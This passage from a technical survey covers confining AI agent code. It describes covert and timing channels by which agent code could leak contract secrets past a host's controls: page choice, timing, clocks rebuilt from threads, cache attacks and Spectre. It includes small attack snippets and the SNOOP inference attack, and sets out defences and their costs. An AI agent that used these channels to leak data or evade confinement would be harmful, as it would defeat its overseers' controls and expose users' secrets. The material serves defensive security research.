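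| How much of a file the agent downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| The delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 |

Offering more topics did not help the attacker, because only half of the readings were correct with 16 distinct topics. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, each test would carry about 1.0 bit, compared with 1.6 bits for four topics. The errors occur because a model does not always choose the expected page. A program that deliberately sends a message does not make these errors, so the host should still assume the full 4 bits for 16 pages.

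Liang and colleagues then built SNOOP, a system that starts with broad topics and narrows them according to each choice. They tested it on four agents, each with three models, using 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns of conversation from 26 user profiles. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's inferences that were right with the share of the true facts the attacker found, and has a maximum of 1.

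SNOOP scored 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the users. It needed about six tests per question. In one configuration, replacing the agent's choices with random ones lowered the score on the questions from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

The set-up helped the attacker in two ways. Liang and colleagues placed their links on pages that agents had visited early in trial runs, and the main scores exclude the 6% of StackExchange questions and 17% of conversation turns for which SNOOP obtained no readable choices.

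None of four existing defences lowered the scores by more than 0.03. One of them was FIDES, whose guarantee does not cover such choices. The requests looked like normal research, so the defences that check for hostile instructions or unrelated actions had little to detect.

### What each defence costs

*AgenticOS* proposes a countermeasure for each of the four signals that remain after it bans raw data streams. The design is conceptual and has no test results.

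| Remaining signal | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time between calls | Send requests in batches at fixed times | Each request waits for the next batch |
| Length of an output | Pad outputs to fixed-size blocks | More data to send and store |
| Whether the code makes a call | Cap the number of calls | Long tasks may run out |
| Choice among acceptable wordings | Use fixed templates or lists of allowed values | No free text |

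Counting outcomes helps to compare such rules. The next table applies several of them to the 32 pages, leaving timing aside.

| Rule for each run | Outcomes the operator can see | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three requests | 33,825 | 15.0 |
| The same, with no repeated pages | 30,785 | 14.9 |
| Up to three different pages, in a fixed order | 5,489 | 12.4 |
| Exactly three different pages, in a fixed order | 4,960 | 12.3 |
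| One of four fixed sets of pages | 4 | 2 |
| All 32 pages every time | 1 | 0 |

Fixing the order and number of requests reduces the possible leak by less than 3 bits. Reducing the choice of pages helps much more, and fetching every page removes the choice completely. For 32 short pages, the host can do this in advance using few resources and give the code the copies. For a large site, the host could offer a few fixed sets of pages instead, but the code might then lack the page it needs.

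Liang and colleagues tested a defence that works partly in this way. It downloads every page linked from the one the agent is reading, and the agent chooses among the local copies. If the agent needs a page that wasn't downloaded, the defence mixes that request with randomly chosen ones. The defence lowered both of SNOOP's scores to 0.39, but the agent fetched more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long.

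The attacker still found 91% of the concepts in the StackExchange questions, but only 29% of the inferences were right, because the extra pages added many false ones. Random extra requests give weaker protection against code that leaks data on purpose, because it can repeat a message until it stands out from the noise. Downloading a fixed set of pages avoids this weakness.

Padding works best when it makes every output the same size. If the host pads the 4,096-character report to a multiple of 1,024 characters, the report can have four lengths, so its length can still carry 2 bits. If the host pads every report to the maximum, the length carries nothing, but even a one-line report then takes up 4,096 characters. The host has to add the padding itself, because code that chose the padding could hide a message in it.

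A template also limits the text. Suppose an outside property manager, who is not allowed to see the contracts, receives a form with ten yes-or-no answers and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The form can be filled in 5,120 ways, so it carries at most about 12.3 bits. That is far less than a page of free text can carry, but the manager no longer gets explanations or warnings about unusual clauses. The host can check that the answers have the right form, but not that they are true, so hostile code could use the ten answers to send part of a price.

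A cap on requests reduces the total information an agent can leak without changing how much each request can carry. It protects a long document or a random key better than a single damaging fact. As Schroeder de Witt argued, an agent may need only one bit to reveal such a fact, and a cap low enough to prevent that would not be useful.

Having a person approve each output before release, a form of declassification, preserves more flexibility but takes time and attention. Lan and colleagues argue that approving every request would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that users often cannot tell whether a request is legitimate. OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can teach people to click through them. A request for a public page on tenancy deposits looks harmless to a reviewer who does not know that an attacker has given it a second meaning. Human review works better for a short report,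 which the reviewer can read in full and compare with the contract, though a message hidden in the choice of words may still get through.

When leaking even one bit of a secret would do harm, blocking every request that depends on secret data gives the strongest protection. The rule has to cover implicit flows as well as the text of addresses. This rule also prevents the code from looking up the law that the lease cites, unless the host has already downloaded it.

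*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a less strict version, in which labels record how much of a secret a value carries. A host could then allow small leaks and block large ones. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate such labels for text a language model has produced, so for now the host has to count the possible outputs where they leave.

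## Closing timing channels

The limit of 15 bits per run on the 32 legal pages covers which pages the code requests, but not when. Code can exceed that limit by varying the delay between requests. Every timing leak needs one party who affects how long something takes and another who measures it. A host can rarely make all code take the same time, so most defences deal with the measurement. The right defence depends on who is measuring: the agent code, someone outside the runtime such as the site's operator, or another program on the same processor.

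### Agent code without a clock

Agent code can learn a secret it was never given by timing the host objects it calls. Hardened JavaScript tries to prevent this by withholding every clock. After `lockdown`, `Date.now()` and `new Date()` no longer work. A compartment also lacks timers and `performance`, the browser's more precise clock, unless the host adds them. `Math.random()` stops working too, because compartments would otherwise share a random number generator, and one program could tell whether another had used it.

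Miller explains why this should work. A language specification states what a program computes but usually not how long it takes. To read a timing signal, a program needs input that varies from moment to moment and that the specification does not fix. In JavaScript, nearly all such input comes from host-supplied objects, such as clocks and network connections. Without them, a program computes the same result whether a neighbouring operation took a microsecond or an hour. The program may still detect which version of the JavaScript engine is running, but the version cannot carry a signal because it does not change during a run.

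Miller invites readers to test the argument in the SES challenge (SES, or Secure ECMAScript, is his name for this restricted form of JavaScript). A secret code has ten characters, each a letter or a digit, so there are 36 possibilities for each. The attacker's program may call a function that says whether a guess is right. The function compares one character at a time, takes 10 ms for each comparison and stops at the first mismatch. With a clock, the attack is easy:

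```js
async function crack(check) {
  let known = '';
  while (known.length < 10) {
    let best = '', longest = -1;
    for (const ch of 'ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ0123456789') {
      const guess = (known + ch).padEnd(10, '-');
      const start = Date.now();
      if (await check(guess)) return guess;
      const took = Date.now() - start;
      if (took > longest) { longest = took; best = ch; }
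    }
    known += best; // the right character took 10 ms longer
  }
}
```

Each guess at the first character takes one comparison, each guess at the second takes two, and so on. The whole attack therefore takes at most about

36 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) × 10 ms = 19.8 seconds.

Without a clock, the program learns only that each guess is wrong, so it has to search 36¹⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) codes. At 10 ms each, that would take more than a million years.

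This protection holds only if the host checks one guess at a time. If it checked guesses in parallel, the program could run two against each other:

```js
const first = await Promise.race([
  check('A---------').then(() => 'A'),
  check('----------').then(() => 'dash'),
]);
// 'dash' comes first only if the secret starts with A
```

The guess made of dashes always fails after 10 ms, so the agent's code can time other calls against it. Any host function that allows several calls at once creates the same problem, unless the host returns the answers in a fixed order.

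Many library packages, such as parsers and formatters, can do without a clock because they receive all their input at the start, compute an answer and stop. Miller accepts that most applications cannot, since they deal with users and networks. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) go further and consider it infeasible to deny attackers real time "except in extremely constrained scenarios". A compartment that runs only a parser is one such scenario, but the contract code is not, because it holds `site` and can read the time from a web page.

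Splitting the task between a reader and a fetcher takes `site` away from the code that reads the contracts, but the reader can use the relay between them as a clock if the fetcher runs in parallel and writes a new number to the relay every millisecond. Running the fetcher to completion before the reader starts prevents this.

### Clocks rebuilt from threads and messages

After researchers showed that a web page could spy on other programs by timing memory accesses, browser makers tried a milder measure and made the clock less precise. The clock had been accurate to a nanosecond in Firefox. Browsers then typically rounded it to 5 microseconds, and the privacy-focused Tor browser rounded it to 100 milliseconds.

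In 2017 Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues, in *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*, showed that this did not work. They built clocks from other features of the browser. The most precise used a second thread that did nothing but count:

```js
// Worker thread: count as fast as possible
while (true) shared[0]++;

// Main thread: read the count before and after an operation
const before = shared[0];
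operation();
const elapsed = shared[0] - before;
```

Two threads that could not share memory could still measure time by passing a message back and forth and counting the exchanges. A program with only a coarse clock could time an operation by waiting for a tick, running the operation, and counting how many small steps fit in before the next tick.

| Source of time | Resolution in Firefox | Resolution in Tor |
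|---|---|---|
| Official clock, after rounding | 5 µs | 100 ms |
| A page sending messages to itself | 45 µs | 40 µs |
| Messages between two worker threads | 20 µs | 15 µs |
| Counting steps between ticks | 0.5 µs | 15 µs |
| Counter in shared memory | 0.002 µs | Not available |

Schwarz and colleagues then used the shared-memory counter to receive data from a program in a virtual machine that had no network hardware. The program sent bits by changing how quickly the computer's main memory responded, and a web page outside the virtual machine measured the difference. The channel carried 11 bits per second and delivered a 3-kilobyte file without errors.

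They also tested Fuzzyfox, a version of Firefox that adds random variation to its clocks and aims to limit them all to a resolution of 100 ms. Some message-based clocks still had a resolution of about a millisecond. They concluded that an attacker who can run arbitrary JavaScript in a browser can probably obtain an accurate enough clock, and that the defence belongs in the operating system or the hardware.

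Browsers have changed since 2017, but the list of features used in these attacks still helps a host decide what to grant. A Hardened JavaScript compartment starts without worker threads, message channels or timers, so the attacks do not contradict Miller's argument, but they do show which additions would undermine it. A host that grants threads, parallel calls or a network connection has also given the code a clock, and a visible count of instructions or garbage collections could serve as one too.

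According to the Hardened JavaScript documentation, many confined programs need timers, and timers are safe if only one party's code runs in the process and the process holds no confidential information. In the contract task, the agent code is allowed to read the contracts, but the host's access keys and other users' documents would have to be in a different process.

Cloudflare has published a compromise for Workers, the platform that runs its agent sandbox. Code can call `Date.now()`, but the function returns the time of the last input or output, so the clock does not advance while the code computes. The platform also provides no threads or shared memory with which to build a counter. Code can still ask a distant server for the time, but network delays vary by far more than the nanoseconds it would need to measure, so an attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. This clock protects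 against code that times the processor, but code can still time a slow service.

### Observers outside the runtime

The site's operator can time the gap between two page requests, whatever the host withholds from the code. Odersky and colleagues concede that code in TACIT could create such a gap by spending more or less time inside `map`, depending on the classified text:

```scala
httpGet(lawSite + "/news")
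lease.map(t => if t.contains("exclusive") then countTo(10_000_000_000L) else 0L)
httpGet(lawSite + "/news")
```

The function passed to `map` only counts, so it holds no capabilities and the compiler accepts it.

To measure the delay, the operator needs a reference point. Bastys, Balliu and colleagues, in *Clockwork*, studied remote observers who see when messages arrive but do not know when the program started. They found that timing reveals a secret to such an observer only when the program combines certain events:

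| Order of events | What the operator can learn from timing |
|---|---|
| The code branches on the lease, then makes one request | Nothing, because the operator does not know when the run began |
| It makes a request, branches on the lease, then makes another request | The time the branch took |
| It reads a clock, branches on the lease, then sends the clock reading in a request | The time the branch took, from the difference between the reading and the arrival |
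| It branches on the lease, then makes two requests | Possibly something, because the branch can affect how fast later code runs |

Clockwork, a monitor for JavaScript, stops programs that follow the leaking patterns and lets other programs branch on secrets. Bastys and colleagues tried it on small automation apps from the IFTTT platform and on an electronic voting library. Clockwork blocked the apps that leaked through timing and accepted harmless ones that used the clock.

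Removing the code's clock therefore helps against an outside observer only when the code makes a single request and would otherwise include its own starting time, and the observer does not know when the run began. Someone who started the run by emailing the agent knows roughly when it began. The contract code may also make three requests, and limiting it to one after it opens a lease would often prevent it from finishing the task.

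### Release at fixed deadlines

The host can let the code finish at any time but release the result only at certain times. Suppose the release times are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds after the call begins. The host then releases a result at 8 seconds whether it was ready after 5 seconds or 7. It discards any result that takes longer than 64 seconds.

```js
async function releaseAtDeadline(job, send) {
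  const start = Date.now();        // the host keeps its own clock
  const result = await job();      // the job runs in another process
  const taken = Date.now() - start;
  const due = [1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64].find((s) => s * 1000 >= taken);
  if (due === undefined) return;   // too late: the host sends nothing
  await sleep(due * 1000 - taken);
  send(result);
}
```

An observer can distinguish eight outcomes: the seven deadlines and "never finished". The timing of the call therefore carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so sending a random 128-bit key this way would take at least 43 calls. With k deadlines, the limit is log₂ (k + 1) bits per call, whatever the code does and however precise the observer's clock is.

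Fewer deadlines leak less but add more waiting:

| Deadlines for a job of up to 64 seconds | Outcomes | Bits | Longest added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 65 | 6.0 | 1 second |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds | 8 | 3 | 32 seconds |
| 64 seconds only | 2 | 1 | 64 seconds |

With doubling deadlines, a job that runs for more than a second returns its result in at most twice its running time. If the host instead uses a single 64-second deadline and sends a standard message when the job has not finished, the timing reveals no information, but every job takes the full 64 seconds.

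The limit applies to one call that produces one result. A program that sends a stream of messages can signal at every step. Ford's *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* describes a queue that releases at most one message at each tick of a clock. An observer learns only whether the queue was empty at that tick, so the stream leaks at most one bit per tick. Seven ticks could carry 7 bits, compared with 3 bits for a single result that can leave at any of seven times.

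In the contract task, deadlines add to the bits that the choice of pages already carries. The code may make up to three requests, each for one of 32 pages. If each request also leaves at one of seven deadlines after the previous one, the operator can distinguish 32 × 7 = 224 versions of each request. The number of possible sequences is

1 + 224 + 224² + 224³ = 11,289,825,

which can carry about 23.4 bits, compared with 15 for the pages alone. Sending all the requests together at one fixed time would bring the total back to 15 bits, but the code would have to choose all three pages before seeing any of them.

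The calculation fails if the start time depends on the secret. Code that chooses when to begin a call can leak the secret through that choice, so the host must start the call on its own schedule or measure from the previous release. The host's timer must also keep running if the agent code enters an infinite loop, so the job needs a separate process.

### Timing labels

When several users' jobs share a computer, one user's load can delay another user's results. The host then needs to know whose secrets a delay might reveal. Ford's solution is to give each object two labels, one for its content and one for its timing. The timing label also states how fast information might leak. For example, a result might have the label

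{A / A∞, B₁}.

The part before the slash means that the content comes only from Alice's data. The part after it means that the arrival time may reveal Alice's data at any rate and Bob's at no more than 1 bit per second.

Suppose a shared processor runs Alice's and Bob's jobs according to demand. Alice's job finishes later if Bob's is long, so her result initially has the timing label A∞, B∞. The system must not deliver it to her, because the delay could reveal anything about Bob's data. If the provider sends her results through a queue that releases one per second, the timing label becomes A₁, B₁, because the queue limits what the timing can reveal about either customer. The system may then deliver the results if both customers have agreed to leaks of up to 1 bit per second.

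Keeping the content label separate works only if jobs cannot measure time. If Alice's job could read a clock or use a second thread as a counter, it could write the delays caused by Bob's job into its own output, and the content would need Bob's label too. Ford therefore runs jobs deterministically, so that their output depends only on their explicit inputs. Miller relies on the same condition, but here the operating system enforces it, for parallel programs as well.

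The provider could avoid the leak altogether by giving each customer a separate processor or a fixed share of time, whether or not they use it. Ford's scheme lets the provider use idle capacity but allows a small leak. Ford had neither formalised nor tested the proposal. It covers only leaks between jobs inside a cloud, not what an outsider learns from traffic on the public network. The host still has to count deadlines for the legal site.

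### Caches and Spectre

A program on the same processor can measure the agent code without receiving any message from it. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. Programs that share a cache push out each other's data, and a program can detect this by timing its own memory accesses. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe a common method called prime-and-probe:

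1. The receiver fills the cache with its own data.
2. The sender runs and reads memory in a pattern that depends on the secret, which pushes out some of the receiver's data.
3. The receiver reads its data again and times each access. A slow access means that the sender used that part of the cache.

Contract code could send a clause this way to another customer's program without an outlet or a clock, because the other program does the timing. The method can also work against a program that wasn't written to leak anything. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG, in which a spy program on another processor core read a secret key from the pattern of cache use during decryption.

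The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in 2018, extended the danger to code that never uses the secret in its normal operation. To save time, a processor guesses the result of a test and runs ahead before it knows the answer. Consider a program that checks an index before using it:

```js
if (i < list.length) probe[list[i] * 4096];
```

1. The attacker calls this code many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor comes to expect the test to succeed.
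2. The attacker then supplies a value far beyond the end of the list. The processor guesses that the test will succeed and reads whatever is stored at that place in memory, such as a byte of an access key. It uses the byte to choose an element of `probe`.
3. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the chosen element stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times an access to each element of `probe`. The fast one reveals the byte.

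An attacker using Spectre still cannot forge an object capability. But an object-capability language relies on a software check to keep one object from reading another's private data, and the processor can speculatively run past that check. Miller notes that Spectre leaks more within a process than between processes. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so code run speculatively in one process usually cannot reach another's data.

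For this reason, browser makers moved different websites into separate processes, and Hardened JavaScript's documentation tells hosts to keep secrets out of any process where code can use timers. Miller warns against relying on processes alone, because developers cannot realistically give every package its own process. He also recommends object boundaries inside each process, because they still protect integrity.

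### Time protection in seL4

Separate processes still share caches and other hardware, so prime-and-probe attacks work between them. Ge and colleagues proposed that the operating system provide *time protection*, as it already provides memory protection. They built it into seL4, the capability-based kernel whose earlier proofs cover storage channels but not timing channels.

Time protection groups programs into domains and prevents one domain from affecting the speed of another. For large caches, the kernel uses page colouring. Each page of memory can occupy only one region of the cache, known as its colour, so domains with different colours never compete. A cache of size S in which each address has w possible places, with pages of size P, has

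S / (w × P) colours.

The tested Arm processor has 4 KiB pages and a 1 MiB cache with 16 places for each address, which gives the cache 16 colours. The smallest cache on the tested Intel processor has only one colour, so it cannot be divided and the kernel has to clear it whenever it switches domains.

Ge and colleagues set five requirements:

- The kernel clears the caches and other state inside a processor core when it switches domains.
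- Each domain has its own copy of the kernel's code and almost all its data.
- The kernel accesses the small amount of data that domains still share in a predictable way.
- Every switch takes the same time, because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed more data.
- Only interrupts that belong to the current domain can occur while it runs, apart from the timer that ends its turn.

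They measured how many bits a receiver could learn from each signal:

| Channel | Without protection | With time protection |
|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache, Intel | 4.0 bits | None detected |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2.7 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Kernel code shared between domains, Intel | 0.79 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| Time between the receiver's turns, Arm | 1.4 bits | None detected |

The kernel channel alone had carried 395 bits per second. Protection closed every channel tested on the Arm processor. On the Intel processor, the second-level cache still leaked, probably because the kernel cannot fully reset the hardware prefetcher, which fetches data in advance. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 0.006 bits.

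The defence slows programs only slightly when switches are infrequent. Switching domains on the Intel processor took about 30 µs, compared with less than 1 µs without protection and 271 µs if the kernel cleared every cache. The kernel then waited until 58.8 µs had passed, so that all switches took the same time. If each domain runs for 10 ms at a time, the waiting slows programs by about 0.7%.

Restricting a program to half the cache slowed most of the benchmark programs by less than 2%. In a fuller test, four programs shared a core with an attacker that constantly probed the caches. With half the cache and all protections on, the programs ran between 5.5% slower and 2% faster. The faster program sped up because the attacker could no longer push its data out of the cache.

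These figures apply to domains that take turns running. Two programs running at the same time on different cores can still signal through the connection to main memory, so Ge and colleagues allow only one domain to run at once when they want to confine a deliberate sender. In a public cloud they aim only to stop accidental leaks, because customers' programs can communicate with the outside world anyway. Contract code that holds `site` can do so too, through its requests, so time protection would not confine it until the host had also dealt with those requests.

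### Hardware support and proofs

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, states on its project page *Time Protection* that complete protection is not possible on present hardware. Processors lack instructions that reset all the state that affects speed. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Nils Wistoff and colleagues describe their design for such an instruction, `fence.t`, which clears the state inside a core and makes the time a switch takes independent of what ran before.

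They added the instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction closed all known channels inside the core, increased the circuit's size by 0.4% and took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache. That processor is fairly simple, but *fence.t.s* (2024), by Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, reports that a version of the instruction also closed the measured channels in a faster core that reorders instructions. A RISC-V committee is considering adding the instruction to the standard.

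Measurements can miss a channel that nobody tested, so Buckley and colleagues set out to prove that none exists. An exact proof would require knowing the order in which the processor accesses memory, which manufacturers do not specify. They instead track the set of addresses that the kernel might access while working for a domain. If that set always stays inside the domain's own part of memory, the order does not matter.

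Their 2023 proof shows that a kernel provides time protection if its model tracks these addresses correctly and the hardware meets a list of requirements. They had not yet proved that seL4 satisfies these conditions, and they considered only a single core and domains that never communicate.

The attempt exposed a flaw in the original design. Ge and colleagues had loaded the remaining shared data into the cache during every switch, so that it would always be in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that this does not guarantee a known state, because the result depends on cache replacement rules that manufacturers generally do not publish. They now think the kernel can reduce the shared data to public scheduling information, which it always reads in the same order.

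The proof for seL4 is still incomplete. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the group's first plan had required changes at more than 125 places in the kernel's specification and broken hundreds of existing proofs. At least 685 still needed repair when the group changed its approach. The group now fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance and is proving, for the abstract model of the kernel, that the domain's objects never refer to anything outside that set. It has begun work on extending the proof to the C code.

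Shared memory can also leak information between domains that are allowed to communicate in only one direction. If a fetcher sends data to a reader through shared memory, the reader's accesses change what is in the cache, and the fetcher can measure the difference. The one-way relay in the split contract task would then leak information from the reader to the fetcher, even though its code is correct.

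Sison summarised tests that Varun Sethu, a student in the group, ran on several remedies. Copying the data between separate areas of memory during a switch closes the channel but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving some cache colours for shared memory wastes space, since a typical Arm board has only 16. Preloading the shared memory into the cache still leaks when the area is large. The group is now testing hardware that can clear one part of a large cache, but still has to make that operation take a fixed time.

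### Matching the defence to the observer

A timing defence that works against one observer can be useless against another:

| Who measures | Suitable defence | Main cost | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent code | No clocks, threads, parallel calls or network replies; otherwise, other parties' secrets in separate processes | The code cannot respond to real time, or the host needs more processes | Rounding the clock |
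| The site's operator | Fixed release times, or requests that finish before the code opens a contract | Waiting, or less choice of pages | Removing the code's clock |
| Another program on the same hardware | A dedicated machine, or time protection on suitable hardware | Idle capacity, or slower switches and a smaller share of the cache | Separate processes alone |

For the contract task, the order in which the two programs run matters more than any change to the clock. If the host runs the fetcher first and starts the reader only after the last reply has arrived, the contracts cannot affect when requests reach the site. The reader then needs no release deadlines to keep timing information from the site's operator, and it can no longer use the relay as a clock. If the two programs run at the same time on one computer, the reader can slow the fetcher by using the processor heavily, and the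 operator can see the delay.

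## Limiting processor time, memory and storage

The reader can slow the fetcher because loops, like arrays, are part of the language and need no capability. Even with an empty `globals` list, agent code can run either of these lines:

```js
while (true) {}                                             // occupies the thread
const a = []; while (true) a.push(new Array(1e6).fill(0));  // fills the memory
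```

The host has to limit agent code's processor time, memory and storage from outside the code. It also has to decide whose limits apply to resources used elsewhere on the code's behalf, such as memory that the host allocates to answer a call.

### Where to put process boundaries

As Miller pointed out, nothing can protect an object from a loop in its own thread. A timer in that thread does not help either:

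```js
setTimeout(() => { stop(); }, 1000);
c.evaluate('while (true) {}');  // the timer never fires
```

JavaScript runs a timer's function only after the current code returns, so the loop also blocks the function that should stop it. The supervisor therefore has to run in another thread. Besides processes, Miller names workers and vats as units that a system can defend. A vat is a group of objects that share one thread and communicate with other vats only through messages.

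Two programs can share a thread if one is useless without the other. For example, the reader can share its thread with a parser because it cannot continue until the parser returns a result. The host's supervisor and other users' tasks need their own threads.

Workers start faster than processes but provide less protection. Stopping a worker ends its loop, but all the workers in a process share its memory, and one that uses it up can crash the rest. An operating system can limit a process's memory and kill the process without cooperation from the code inside it. For the contract task, the host, the fetcher and the reader should each run in a separate process.

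### Fuel, epochs and timeouts

Once the code is in a separate process, the host needs a rule for when to stop it. Wasmtime, a runtime for WebAssembly, offers two such rules. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from many languages. A host can run JavaScript in it by compiling a JavaScript engine to WebAssembly.

The first method, called fuel, counts instructions:

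1. The host puts an amount of fuel, such as 10,000 units, into the program's store, which holds its memory and other state. A new store contains no fuel.
2. The compiler adds instructions that subtract fuel as the program runs. The host can set a price for each type of instruction, with a charge per byte for those that copy data.
3. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime either ends the program with an error called a trap or pauses it and lets the host decide whether to continue.

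According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, a program given the same amount of fuel always stops at the same place, unless something else makes it behave differently. This lets a developer reproduce a failure exactly. But the fuel balance after a trap may be slightly wrong, so the host should not use it for exact billing.

The second method uses epochs. A host thread increases a shared counter at regular intervals, and the compiled code compares the counter with a deadline at the start of every function and on every pass through a loop. The program cannot skip these checks. If the counter advances every 10 ms and the deadline is 100 ticks away, the program runs for between 0.99 and 1 second, plus the time it takes to reach the next check. The point where it stops varies from run to run.

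In some measurements, programs ran two to three times as fast with epochs as with fuel, because checking a counter that rarely changes takes less work than updating an instruction count. Epochs still slow programs by about 10%, and by 14.4% in a test with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Wasmtime's developers are working on a replacement that reduced the slowdown in that test to 2.8%. With this replacement, the program reads from a special page of memory, and the host makes that page unreadable to interrupt the program.

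A wall-clock timeout is simpler. A supervisor in another process kills the program if it is still running after, say, 60 seconds. This works for any language and adds no checks to the code, but it counts time that the program spends waiting. On a busy computer, a harmless program may time out because other programs delayed it. *SchedBlame* (2026) describes a tool that shows which containers were running while another container waited for the processor. The tool does not cover delays from shared caches or memory bandwidth. It also wrongly attributes a wait to outside containers when the cause was a limit on the waiting container's own parent group.

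| | Fuel | Epochs | Wall-clock timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | WebAssembly instructions | Ticks of a counter that the host advances | Elapsed time |
| Does the program stop at the same place each time? | Yes, if nothing else varies | No | No |
| Slowdown | Largest | About 10–14% | None from added checks |
| Can it interrupt a blocked host call? | No | No | Yes, if it kills the process or the host can cancel the call |
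| Main gap | Work that the host does for the program | Long single instructions | Several threads can use many cores before the deadline |

Wasmtime's fuel and epoch limits don't cover time spent waiting on host calls. If the code calls `site.get` and the site never replies, the program executes no instructions, so it uses no fuel and reaches no epoch check. Wasmtime's documentation recommends asynchronous host functions, which return control to the host while they wait, and an ordinary timeout around the whole run. If a host function does heavy work, such as searching a large file, it should subtract fuel for that work.

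Epochs also cannot interrupt an instruction that copies a block of memory, because the check comes only at the start of the instruction. Wasmtime's documentation gives the extreme case of a program that copies 128 GiB in one instruction. At 10 GB per second, that would take about 14 seconds. Limiting the program to 1 GiB of memory would reduce the longest copy to about a tenth of a second.

Neither counter covers compilation, which happens before the program runs. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts a running program that loops forever despite its fuel limit as a vulnerability, but not code that makes the compiler loop forever. A host that compiles whatever an agent writes should therefore run the compiler in a process with its own limits. Alternatively, it can compile a JavaScript engine once and run the agent's scripts inside it, where fuel also covers reading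 each script.

### Memory that the host allocates

Wasmtime's *Trait ResourceLimiter* describes a function that the host supplies to limit a program's memory. Before a block of memory grows, the runtime calls this function with the current and requested sizes. If the host refuses, the program receives −1 and can continue with the memory it has. The host can also end the program with a trap.

The function receives the size of one block, but a program may have up to 10,000 blocks by default, so the host has to add up their sizes or allow fewer blocks. The limit also doesn't cover memory that threads share, Wasmtime's own records or anything that the host's functions allocate.

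The last omission led to a serious flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes how a program could stay within its own limit and still exhaust the host's memory through ordinary system calls. It could collect an unlimited number of handles, which are references to things the host keeps for it, or make the host allocate a buffer of any size. Such a call takes only a few instructions, so it uses almost no fuel. Wasmtime is written in Rust, where a failed memory allocation by default ends the whole process, including every other program running in it.

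The fix added several limits. By default, version 42 lets a program hold at most one million handles and pass at most 128 MiB to the host in one call. The second limit applies to each call, so 50 programs each passing 128 MiB at once could still occupy 6.25 GiB. NIST's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail* warns that the corrected older versions do not prevent the attack in their default configuration, because strict limits might break existing programs, so an assessor has to check the settings as well as the version number. A host's own functions also need limits. In the contract task, `report.write` may copy the text before saving it, and the host needs to limit that copy.

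### Allocation as a capability

A host doesn't have to use its own memory to serve a caller if the caller must supply that memory. KeyKOS, a capability operating system from the 1980s and the predecessor of EROS, did this with space banks. A space bank is an object capability that lets its holder allocate a certain amount of storage. A client that asks a server to create something also passes it a bank, and the server allocates from that bank instead of its own.

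If the bank runs out, only that client's request fails. The client can destroy the bank at any time, which frees everything allocated from it, so the server cannot hold on to the client's storage. The server must therefore handle objects that disappear while in use. When it is unclear how much storage a server will need, the client can pass it a small bank split off from its own and risk only that amount.

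A JavaScript host can treat disk space in the same way:

```js
function makeBank(bytes) {
  let left = bytes;
  const take = (n) => {
    if (!Number.isSafeInteger(n) || n < 0 || n > left) {
      throw new RangeError('cannot allocate that much');
    }
    left -= n;
  };
  return harden({
    take,
    split(n) { take(n); return makeBank(n); },
  });
}

const taskBank = makeBank(50_000_000);
const report = makeReport(file, taskBank.split(25_000_000));
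```

Here `makeReport` keeps the bank inside the `report` object and calls `take` before each write. If the agent code could supply the bank, it might pass a fake one whose `take` method does nothing, so the host would have to check that the bank was genuine. The bank cannot limit ordinary arrays, because JavaScript does not call `take` before creating an array.

The seL4 kernel closes that gap by requiring a capability for all memory. After start-up, the kernel allocates no memory on its own. It gives the free memory to the first program as "untyped" capabilities, and a program must convert some of this memory to create a thread, a page table or any other kernel object. A program without untyped memory therefore cannot make the kernel allocate anything.

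Newer versions of seL4 treat processor time similarly. A thread can run only if it has a scheduling context, which might allow 2 ms of processor time in every 10 ms. An infinite loop in that thread could then use only a fifth of one core. A client can lend its scheduling context to a server during a call, so the server's work counts against the client's limit.

Capabilities do not by themselves limit resource use. In *Demons in the Shared Kernel*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested Fuchsia, a Google operating system whose programs refer to kernel objects through handles. Fuchsia did not limit how many handles a program could create, and a program with only basic rights crashed the whole system by using up all the available handles.

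When programs share an object, the system must decide whose memory limit it counts toward. Suppose two programs use the same 12 MB copy of a tenancy law. Linux counts memory toward the limit of whichever group of processes uses it first, so the copy doesn't count toward the second program's limit. Dividing the 12 MB equally seems fairer, but when one program exits, the other's share doubles, which might push it over its limit although it has done nothing new. For the contract task, it is simpler to count shared pages toward the parent's limit, because the parent exists for as long as either child does.

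### Control groups and coding agents

Most hosts run agent code on Linux, where the kernel counts and limits the combined resource use of a set of processes called a control group. New processes join their parent's group, and groups can contain smaller groups.

A processor quota might allow a group 50 ms of processor time in every 100 ms, or half of one core. This limits the rate but not the total, so a program that loops forever would still use 12 hours of processor time a day. `memory.high` sets a soft limit on memory use, above which the kernel slows the group and reclaims memory. `memory.max` sets a hard limit, and the kernel kills processes in the group if it cannot keep memory use below that limit.

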